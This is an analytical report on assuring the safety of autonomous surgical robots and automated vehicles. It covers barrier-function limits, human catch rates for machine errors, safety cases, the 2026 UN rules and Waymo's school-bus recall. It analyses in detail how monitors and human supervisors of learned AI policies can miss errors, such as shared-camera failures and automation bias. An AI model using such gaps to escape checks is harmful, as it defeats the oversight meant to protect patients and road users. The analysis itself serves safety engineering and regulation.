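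General-purpose models have done worse than small specialised ones. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had a robot grasp a piece of bowel where a surgeon pointed and hold it taut. Two general vision-language-action models failed all 20 trials in a plastic abdomen. One made movements the researchers describe as dangerous, and the other often pulled before it had a grip. A specialised policy with 53 million parameters succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, and in 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. In two of the three failures on pig bowel, the robot grasped two loops at once and still finished the retraction, so a check on the final tension alone might have passed them. Mazza and colleagues also ran the policy in live pigs, but they give examples rather than a success rate and attribute failed grasps there partly to poor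 depth perception.

The most advanced live-animal result appeared in September 2026. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and live electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. In three animals the policy went from the first grasp to the cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a controller stopped an arm that was close to its joint limits before the policy had moved it, and the team finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

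Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The policy also requires the current phase of the operation as an input. As well as supervising, the surgeon supplied this by pressing a key, because the vision model meant to supply it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of steps. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the output of a similar vision model cut successful approaches from 81% of runs to 25%. The rabbit results are therefore evidence about the policy and the surgeon combined.

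Yee and colleagues also found that a common offline test, which measures how closely a policy matches the surgeon's recorded motion, gave the best score to the most dangerous policy. As they retrained more of the vision network, the policy's average error on recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument pushed too far off its entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%.

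The model has a smaller role in other live-animal work. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which policies trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) presents its system as an assistant for routine tasks, leaving complex decisions to the surgeon.

### Forbidden regions, force limits and barrier functions

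The oldest limit in robotic surgery is the forbidden region, a volume that the instrument may not enter. Orthopaedic robots use it to keep a saw inside the planned cut. The controller compares the tool's position with the boundary many times a second and blocks any movement that would cross it, whether the command came from a surgeon or a model.

A force limit stops or softens a movement when the tissue pushes back too hard. For example, it helps protect the bowel from being torn by a grasper, even when the camera view is poor. But friction where the instrument passes through the abdominal wall can mask the force at its tip. One threshold also doesn't suit every patient, because inflamed tissue tears more easily than healthy tissue. A force limit on the clip applier can't prevent a clip from being placed on the wrong duct, because closing a clip takes about the same force on either one.

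Stopping at a boundary is harder than it sounds, since a fast tool needs room to slow down. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting speed before the tool arrives. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so that h may fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. If h is the distance d to a vessel and α is 2 per second, the rule becomes

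approach speed ≤ 2d.

The tool may approach the vessel at up to 10 mm/s when it is 5 mm away, but at only 2 mm/s when it is 1 mm away. Even if the model always outputs the maximum speed, the distance after t seconds is 5e^(−2t) mm, so the tool takes 0.8 seconds to go from 5 mm to 1 mm and never reaches the vessel. A filter picks the permitted movement closest to the model's output. It slows only motion towards the vessel, so the tool can still move sideways at full speed.

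The proof assumes that the arm responds immediately. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds on their arms, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. With that lag, a tool that crossed the 5 mm mark at 10 mm/s and was then commanded to move at exactly the speed limit would end up about half a millimetre inside the vessel. Halving α to 1 per second would remove nearly all of the overshoot, but it would also halve the permitted speed at every distance. It would be better to include the arm's response in the proof.

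Yee and colleagues placed simple limits like these around their policy. The controller capped instrument speed at 50 mm/s, although the surgeon's recorded movements reached 110 mm/s. The system would abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and under policy control it never strayed more than 0.84 mm. Electric current could flow only if the policy's request exceeded a threshold twice in succession, the cutting jaw was closed, and the system was armed with the operator's interlock engaged. Engineers could verify a program that enforces these rules. The rules protect the abdominal wall and prevent unintended activation of the current, but none of them uses the position of an organ.

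### What a 2 mm error does to the margin

The rule for approach speed uses the measured distance to the vessel. Suppose the vessel is actually 2 mm closer than the measurement.

| Measured distance | Speed the filter permits | True distance | Speed the rule should permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 3 mm | 6 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 6 mm/s | 1 mm | 2 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 4 mm/s | 0 mm | 0 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s | 1 mm inside | none; withdraw |

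When the measured distance is 2 mm, the tool is already touching the vessel, yet the filter still allows it to advance at 4 mm/s. The software has no fault, and the proof still holds for the vessel's measured position.

Subtracting the largest expected error from the measured distance changes the limit to 2(d − 2), so the tool stops at a measured distance of 2 mm. If the measurement is too low, the tool may actually be 4 mm from the vessel. That is acceptable when the robot is working away from the vessel, but the cystic duct and the cystic artery can lie only a few millimetres apart, and the robot has to clip one without touching the other. With a 2 mm margin around the artery, much of the duct may be out of reach. Engineers could exempt the target from its own forbidden region, but then the limit would not apply when the model is about to take an irreversible action.

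An error of 2 mm is also optimistic for methods that rely on the camera. Yee and colleagues cite position errors of 6–12 mm for two methods that estimate instrument motion from ordinary surgical video, one of which was used in *SurgVIL* (2026) to train robot policies. In two benchmarks, the best camera-based estimators had errors of 2.6–3.0 mm with a clear view. In one of those benchmarks, errors were 5.4–12.4 mm when something blocked the view. A robot can locate its own instruments much more accurately using sensors that measure its joint angles, but it has no such sensors in the artery.

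Engineers can fix the boundary from a scan before bone surgery, but in the abdomen, software has to find the vessel again in every frame. One network labels the pixels that show an artery, another estimates their depth, and the software builds the forbidden region from the two results. The boundary is therefore a model output and can be wrong. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) reports that a general 3D reconstruction model, given a stereo image from a live operation, could not reconstruct the organ's surface or the robot's arm until the researchers retrained it. If the network misses an artery under a layer of fat, the software builds no forbidden region around it, so the limit does not keep the tool away.

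Tissue motion reduces the margin further. Breathing can shift the liver and gallbladder by a centimetre or more. If the tissue moves 10 mm towards the tool over two seconds, it approaches at 5 mm/s. At a distance of 2 mm the rule permits a closing speed of 4 mm/s, so the tool has to retreat at 1 mm/s to comply, even if the model's command was to hold it still. A filter that assumes the vessel is stationary would not make the tool retreat.

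Engineers can partly contain boundary error with the statistical methods used for other perception models. They could measure the error on images from many operations and choose a margin that covers, say, 99.9% of cases. The safety claim then has to account for the remaining 0.1%, and it applies only to patients and equipment like those in the sample.

### The right movement on the wrong duct

Even a perfect boundary around every known vessel would not prevent the main danger in gallbladder surgery, which is mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct and clipping it. The clip applier can still approach slowly, apply the correct force and stay clear of the artery. The movement passes every geometric check because it would be correct on the cystic duct.

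The conditions for applying the current in the rabbit experiment have the same gap. Yee and colleagues report that the cutting jaw was closed in all 108 recorded samples of cautery under policy control. This is good evidence that the current never flowed through an open jaw, but it doesn't show that the jaw had closed on the right tissue.

A monitor for this error would have to establish what the tube connects to. Surgeons do this by clearing away fat and tissue until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. A second network could check for that view and block the clip if it was absent. This check would be useful, but the second network would also be a learned model relying on the same endoscope, so it would share failures with the first, a problem that also weakens learned monitors in cars.

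*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes designs that shift control between surgeon and machine according to how certain the machine's estimates are. This helps when the view is obviously bad, but it doesn't catch confident errors, which are the more likely kind when the bile duct looks like a textbook cystic duct.

### Why surgery often has no safe stop

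The Simplex architecture needs a simple fallback that works from any state in which the system switches to it. Some surgical tasks have one. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports live trials in which a robot controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations. If such a system fails, it can hold the camera still while the surgeon pauses.

When an instrument is in contact with tissue, stopping the robot can be unsafe because the patient's condition continues to change. If scissors have cut halfway through an artery that a clip failed to seal, freezing the arm leaves the artery bleeding. If a grasper is compressing the bleeding point, opening its jaws restarts the bleeding, but keeping them rigidly closed while the patient breathes may tear the vessel. The safe response depends on what the tool is holding and why, and a fallback that could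 determine this would need much of the ability to interpret the operation that the failed model was supposed to have.

The last resort is therefore a surgeon, who needs working instruments to take over. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a surgeon used remotely controlled arms for part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. The arms stopped reporting their state for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. The operation involved no autonomous model, so the surgeon was already in control and still had to wait. A safety case that relies on takeover has to show that the surgeon can control the instruments without the software that failed, or that someone can remove the robot and continue by hand within a stated time.

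### How many errors the surgeon has to catch

Let e be the share of operations in which the model starts to do something that would injure the patient, and c the share of those errors that the surgeon stops in time. Then

harm rate = e × (1 − c).

With an error rate of 1% and a target of 0.01%, the surgeon has to catch 99% of the errors. The table also gives the requirement for the looser target of 0.3%, the rate of major duct injury in emergency keyhole surgery.

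| Model's error rate per operation | Share to catch for 0.01% harm | Share to catch for 0.3% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 90% | none |

The surgeon's catch rate, c, probably falls as the model improves, because people watch a reliable machine less closely. If the model's error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% while c drops from 99% to 90%, the harm rate stays at 0.01%, and the only benefit is that the surgeon's job is easier.

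A high catch rate also takes many operations to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that a surgeon misses no more than one error in 100 requires about 300 errors, and the surgeon must catch them all. If errors occur in 1% of operations, that takes about 30,000 operations.

Timing matters as much as the catch rate. The surgeon has to notice an error, decide to intervene and stop the tool before the error harms the patient. If the error becomes visible only when the scissors begin to close, and they close in one second, a surgeon who needs 1.5 seconds to react and stop them cannot stop such an error in time, however attentive.

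### What happens when people supervise machines

Researchers have measured takeover mostly in drivers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to first respond after a takeover request or critical event. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone. At 25 metres per second, a car covers about 68 metres in 2.7 seconds.

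Drivers take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour to resume control in non-urgent conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest driver took more than 25. Drivers also don't steer steadily as soon as they resume control. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, they needed 35 to 40 seconds to do so.

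These times mostly follow an alarm. A car that has misjudged a gap, or a robot that is about to clip the wrong duct, may give no alarm, so the supervisor has to notice the error unaided. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this on a track. Their 76 participants drove a car with highly reliable assistance for about half an hour, then met a stationary car or a large bag in their lane that the system ignored. Twenty-one (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road.

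In medicine, the better evidence concerns people who approve a machine's suggestions without time pressure. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
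|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If a supervising surgeon caught 46% of a model's errors, a 1% error rate would produce a harm rate of 0.54%, or 54 times the target of 0.01%. The 46% figure comes from grading mammograms, which takes finer judgement than noticing a clip on the wrong tube, so it can't be applied directly to surgery. But it clearly suggests that supervising surgeons would miss some of a model's errors, and experience reduced this problem in mammography without removing it.

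Long use of a machine may also weaken the skills a surgeon needs to take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share of examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed. A surgeon who supervises a robot for years and rarely clips a duct by hand could have a larger decline, because instrument skills need practice.

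There are few comparable measurements of surgeons supervising autonomous instruments. In the rabbit experiment, for instance, a surgeon was ready to intervene at any moment, but Yee and colleagues give no takeover times.

### Whether to count the surgeon

One argument for counting supervision toward certification is that surgeons make many errors and recover from most of them. In *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, assessors in Mexico found errors in 705 of 3,180 steps, mostly repeated or unnecessary actions. Injuries are far rarer, so a system that included an attentive surgeon could tolerate a fairly error-prone model. A certificate that ignored the surgeon would also be odd, since the surgeon is in the room, knows the patient's history and can finish the operation by hand, as happened with the fourth rabbit.

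A surgical robot can also usually pause with its scissors open around a clipped tube while somebody reviews its plan, which a car in an unprotected turn can't do. In the Johns Hopkins task list, only two of the 17 steps are cuts, and a surgeon can still remove a misplaced clip before either one. Requiring approval before each cut would therefore add two decisions to an operation, few enough for the surgeon to take each one seriously, and would remove the reaction-time problem for those cuts.

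The mammography results count against relying on a surgeon to approve the model's decision at a pause, because that is the situation in which people accept wrong suggestions. A surgeon may also miss that the model has chosen the wrong duct. *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 bile duct injuries and attributed 97% of them to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another. A supervising surgeon would see the same misleading image as the model, along with the model's confident recommendation. Both would then err on the same patients, where the hospital was relying on one to catch the other's mistakes.

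Another objection concerns responsibility. If a developer can meet any target by assuming a sufficiently vigilant surgeon, the weakest model passes as easily as the best, and the surgeon takes the blame for any failure the assumption doesn't account for.

A surgeon's approval before a cut deserves some credit as a safeguard, provided that someone has measured how often surgeons reject wrong cuts. A surgeon's continuous monitoring for fast errors deserves very little credit until its effectiveness has been measured too. Instead of just a yes, the approval step could also require new evidence, such as a second camera angle or an X-ray or fluorescent image of the bile ducts. This would give the surgeon information that the model's mistake had not already influenced.

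Researchers could measure the catch rate without 30,000 patients by inserting wrong-duct errors into realistic simulations and counting how many surgeons approve them, much as airport security tests screeners by projecting fake weapons into X-ray scans. Testing three hundred such errors is feasible, although several trials with one surgeon provide less evidence than the same number with different surgeons. The errors would have to be rare within each session, because a surgeon who meets an error in every third case will look much harder than one who has seen none for a year. Researchers would need to repeat the test after a major update, since a retrained model may make mistakes that are harder to see.

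## Safety cases and the approval of automated vehicles

A safety case is a developer's argument that its evidence, taken together, shows a car is fit to carry passengers. That evidence might include a proof about a braking monitor, a crash record and a set of simulated turns, each of which supports a different claim and none of which is enough alone. The international rules adopted in 2026 make the safety case the main thing a manufacturer has to produce.

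### How the parts fit together

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the car makes unprotected turns acceptably safely". The context specifies which streets, weather and software version the claim covers, and what rate of harm counts as acceptable. The developer then divides the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which gives claims, context and evidence different shapes.

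A careful developer also records defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the argument. For example, a test may have used the same phrases as the training data, or good results in a simulator may not carry over to a real junction. The developer has to answer each doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents reusable safety-case templates for cars that take spoken or written instructions from passengers. The paper applies them to SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. Passenger instructions add a hazard that older driving systems didn't have. A passenger who says "turn left now" may not have seen an oncoming van, and a model trained to follow instructions might turn anyway.

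The researchers began with a type of hazard analysis that carmakers already use. They listed five functions of SimLingo and nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and asked what would happen in each if a function failed. Because the usual analysis covers only hazards, they added "safe events", in which the model should do what the passenger asks. The analysis led to two templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

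The table applies the templates to an unprotected turn. The evidence is invented, and the last two rows go beyond SimLingo's templates.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses "turn now" when an oncoming car is too close | 3,000 simulated turns with a dangerous instruction, none obeyed | The test phrases resemble the training phrases |
| The model obeys when the gap is safe | 1,000 simulated turns with a safe instruction, 990 obeyed | The model may respond to the wording and ignore the gap |
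| If the model wrongly obeys, the monitor blocks the path | A proof about the monitor's code, and 300 staged errors, all caught | The monitor and the model use the same cameras |
| Simulated results hold on the road | Similar rates of hard braking in simulation and on the road | Real passengers mumble, shout and change their minds |

The second row is necessary because a car that ignored every instruction would pass the first test perfectly.

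The developer can combine some of these results into a limit on harm caused by instructions:

P(harm per turn) ≤ P(dangerous instruction) × P(model obeys it) × P(monitor misses the error).

The second factor applies only to turns with a dangerous instruction, and the third only to turns in which the model obeys one. Suppose fleet records show that passengers give a dangerous instruction in at most one turn in 1,000. The simulated turns limit the second factor to one in 1,000, and the staged errors limit the third to one in 100. The product of the three limits is 10⁻⁸, or one turn in 100 million.

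If each of these limits holds at 95% confidence, however, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, which leaves the combined claim with only 85% confidence. To restore 95% overall, each limit needs about 98.3%, which takes roughly 4,100 simulated turns and 410 staged errors. The formula doesn't include the claim about simulation, but if that claim is false, the developer can learn little about the road from the test results.

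Yu and colleagues show that engineers can fill in the templates for one system. They don't measure how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction, and they report no independent review of the finished case. The case's top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only in a simulator where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. They require the car to accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator's scoring system. They leave ambiguous and malicious instructions to later work. The templates are therefore a useful list of things to argue, but they are not evidence that any car handles instructions safely.

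Several standards help developers decide what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, an American standard, lists the topics an autonomous vehicle's safety case must address but sets no pass mark. ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes without malfunctioning, as when an image-recognition network mistakes the white side of a lorry for sky. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components themselves, including how developers choose training data, test a model and monitor it after release.

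### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a separate agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may choose to turn into law.

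Reports differ on when the UN Regulation takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month". The United Nations (2026) legal notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would be adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027. Until then it is legally still a draft, despite the vote in June. The Global Technical Regulation had no such waiting period because the forum's vote was enough to establish it.

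Both instruments apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain, from Level 3 upwards. They require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To do this, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. In the safety case, the manufacturer must then show that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level.

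The manufacturer must also show that its simulation tools are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests if they are not persuaded. After selling the cars, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-related events. Each car must record data on its automated driving, which investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

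The driving requirements are broad. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No clause sets a permitted number of collisions per million miles. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

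This gives the manufacturer a lot of influence over its own target. A proposed addition to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They could use crash data for a population of drivers or a description of good driving behaviour, with no presumption that any method is better than another. Levy and Perl, by contrast, wanted an authority to publish the tolerable failure rate before testing. An authority under the UN rules can reject a weak benchmark, but it has no published number to cite in doing so.

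Some of the checking rules are also unfinished. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) found that some requirements in the UN Regulation have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Guidance on interpreting the regulation is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is likely to enter into force, so authorities could read the same clause differently in the meantime. This matters because, under mutual recognition, a weak review in one country could put a car on sale in others. When Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence would apply to countries that receive an approval, Britain answered that it would apply only to the country that grants one.

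A Japanese paper of October 2026 lists further problems with cars driven by a single large model: the model's decisions are only partly visible, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of a crash is hard to find. Japan proposes that regulators agree on the issues before deciding whether such models need their own requirements. The existing requirements apply in the meantime, but an assessor must work out what counts as adequate evidence for a network whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

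Regulators have also not decided how to treat companies that supply a driving system to several carmakers, as NVIDIA and Wayve hope to do. Britain has suggested that an authority might approve the system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the same audit for every car model. But the British paper warns that dividing the requirements between the companies may be hard, that one might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For instance, a claim about braking depends on both the supplier's software and the carmaker's brakes.

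The FIA, an international federation of motoring and motorsport organisations, welcomed the two instruments. But in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. An approval under the new rules will mean that an authority accepted a manufacturer's argument, so its value will depend on what the authority was able to check.

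### Who judges the evidence

Countries disagree most about whether an official has to accept the evidence before the cars go on the road.

| Place | Main rules | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | The regulation, from about 30 January 2027 | An approval authority, before sale |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with safety principles still in draft | The government, before the car may legally drive itself |
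| China | Mandatory national standards, from 1 July 2027 | The government, before sale |
| United States | No federal safety rule for automated driving | The manufacturer before sale, and NHTSA afterwards if it suspects a defect |

Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises the UN standard as matching a competent and careful driver without creating unreasonable risk. Britain's draft principles set nearly the same standard for the car, so a manufacturer could probably reuse much of one safety case for the other. The British draft also has two other objectives, on overall road safety and on risk to particular groups. Evidence about a single car can't satisfy these because both depend on how many cars there are and where they drive.

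China helped write the UN rules. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's national regulation follows the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. More detail makes it easier for two assessors to reach the same verdict on a car. It also gives manufacturers a more precise target, so they may pay less attention to dangers the written requirements don't cover.

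In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which sets requirements for how an automated system drives. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but no federal official has to accept a safety case first. The Global Technical Regulation doesn't change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and to give written notice if they decide they can't. Sidley thinks the US "almost certainly" will not adopt the text.

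One legal obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that any laboratory can test a car and get the same result. A requirement to "present a convincing argument" would not qualify, unlike a requirement to stop within a given distance from 60 miles an hour. NHTSA's planned rulemaking mainly concerns existing standards that assume a human driver, such as those for gear displays and windscreen wipers. It would make cars without manual controls easier to sell, but would not establish that they drive safely.

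NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance, and the public can comment until at least 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

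Under self-certification, the regulator acts after deployment, so it can use evidence from the road, which is better than anything available beforehand, and it does not delay a good system while officials read documents. But passengers and pedestrians are exposed to any mistake in the manufacturer's argument until the regulator notices it. Approval before sale reduces that exposure only if the authority employs people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

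### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned cars that passed such buses. The company says it builds safety cases for its vehicles, but it has not published the full case for this fleet, so outsiders have to infer what went wrong from the cars' behaviour.

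A safety case for automated cars would need a claim that they obey traffic law and, under it, a claim that they recognise a school bus and its lights, stop in time, and remain stopped. Waymo's validation layer is meant to check planned paths against traffic law, but it let through paths that led past stopped school buses. Either the layer did not enforce this rule in the relevant situations, or it relied on perception data that missed the bus's signals. In both cases, the safety argument relied on the layer to enforce this rule more than was justified.

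Waymo's low crash rate could not have revealed the fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car illegally passes one in 100 stopped school buses, and that a child is in its path on one in 10,000 of those occasions. The fleet would then put one child in immediate danger for every million stopped buses it met. Injuries would stay rare for years even though the cars broke the law every day.

Indicators meant to give earlier warning could also have missed cars passing stopped buses. A European Commission paper, also in GlobalAutoRegs' collection, tested measures of risky driving on American data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead, the better of two measures, rated a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for time to collision and 50% for guessing. But a car passing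 a stopped bus on an empty road may have nothing in front of it, and both measures would then look normal. Detecting this fault requires an indicator that counts stopped buses and checks what the car did at each one.

Much of the public evidence of Waymo's violations came from outside the company. Austin's school district documented them with school bus cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. The pattern might have taken longer to emerge if the district had not installed these cameras to catch human drivers.

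NHTSA does not approve a software remedy before a company installs it, so Waymo decided when the remedy for this recall was ready. Most of the violations came after the remedy was supposedly in place, so whatever tests the company ran beforehand did not predict how the cars would behave on the road.

Waymo's later statement that it had received no citations since March 2026 is encouraging but hard to interpret. A citation requires a police officer to witness the violation or a camera to record it. Few school buses run in the summer holidays, so the lack of citations over those weeks is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how many stopped buses the fleet encountered and how many it passed. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a maximum violation rate of one in 1,000, if the encounters were varied enough to represent normal traffic.

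The UN rules might have helped, because an authority would have seen the safety case before the cars went into service and the manufacturer would have had to report safety-related events. But the rules don't specify how many tests must involve school buses. An assessor would still have had to think of asking for such tests, and would have had little reason to in a country where drivers don't have to stop for a stopped school bus.

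### When a manufacturer updates the model

Waymo's remedy was an update, and a company that regularly retrains its driving model issues many updates. The UN rules bar AI that modifies itself in service, because an authority could not know which version of the car it had approved. They still allow a developer to retrain the model on its own premises and send the result to the fleet.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft UN guidance from 2023 recommended that updates to AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. The number of changed parameters is no guide, because retraining can change every weight in a network and leave its driving almost the same, or barely change the weights and alter its behaviour at one kind of junction. Update thresholds are a listed topic for a second phase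 of work, which is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029.

A safety case at least shows which evidence an update has put in doubt. If the instruction-following model in the earlier example were retrained, the developer would have to repeat the simulated turns, because those results describe the old weights. The proof about the monitor's code would still hold, but the 300 staged errors might not resemble the new model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases for autonomous systems are expensive to build and difficult to maintain. A developer that releases a new version every month would have to repeat this work each time.

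The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" to reduce that burden. Authorities would audit how a company handles its training data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, instead of approving each new model. This is practical because no authority has the staff to examine every version, but it shifts responsibility for judging each one back to the manufacturer. A company with an audited process can still release a bad model, as Waymo's remedy suggests. A reasonable compromise would let the company release routine updates itself, provided it repeats a fixed set of tests agreed with the authority, but require fresh approval for updates meant to correct a known safety fault.

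### The problem of confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long objected that safety cases encourage people to look for the wrong evidence. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, rather than for ways it could kill someone. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

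The SimLingo procedure shows how easily this can happen. For each claim at the bottom of the tree, the published algorithm searches the system's documents for suitable evidence and attaches it. It has no step for seeking evidence against the claim or for handling a claim that no document supports. Yu and colleagues say that analysts can correct weaknesses in the templates and that the tree can reveal missing safety requirements. But an analyst under pressure to finish could follow the algorithm exactly and never look for a counterexample.

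Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from people and would affect any method. A developer can tune its car to pass a fixed list of tests, and the list doesn't show why passing should mean that the car is safe. A written argument exposes its assumptions, so a critic can challenge them one at a time. This reply is fair, but it assumes that a critic has access to the safety case and a reason to challenge it.

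Some researchers therefore build criticism into the method by requiring the developer to list defeaters and eliminate them one by one. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to generate defeaters with language models. A model could save time by finding obvious gaps, but it may miss the same unusual dangers as its human users, so its list can't establish that nothing is missing.

Another reply relies on independent assessors, but they help only if they can refuse approval without losing business. Under the UN system, a manufacturer can often choose which country's authority to approach, so an authority known for tough questions may lose applicants to a more lenient one. Publishing the tolerable failure rate before testing, as Levy and Perl propose, would make such leniency easier to see.

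A reviewer told to find reasons to reject the car would very likely have put stopping for school buses on the list, since every American driver learns that rule. The reviewer would also have had to test it independently, because the company's own checks failed to show that the remedy did not work. An authority could do this by keeping some test scenarios secret, running them on each major version, and asking school districts and the police about violations the manufacturer's monitoring may have missed.

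## What medical device regulators ask of autonomous surgical robots

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles, but a company that wants to sell a surgical robot must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Surgeons control the soft-tissue robots that FDA has allowed onto the market. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes such a device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control. FDA has no settled requirements for a machine that would clip and cut a duct by itself, so a developer would have to piece them together from rules and proposals written mostly for other products.

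### The routes to the American market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company has to show. Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices, described the regulatory routes in a talk, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, and a similar device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device |
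| De Novo | Moderate risk, but no similar device exists | That general rules plus new "special controls" can manage the risk |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself |

A fourth route requires only that a device's probable benefit outweigh its risk, but it is limited to devices that would treat fewer than 8,000 Americans a year, and gallbladder disease is far too common for that.

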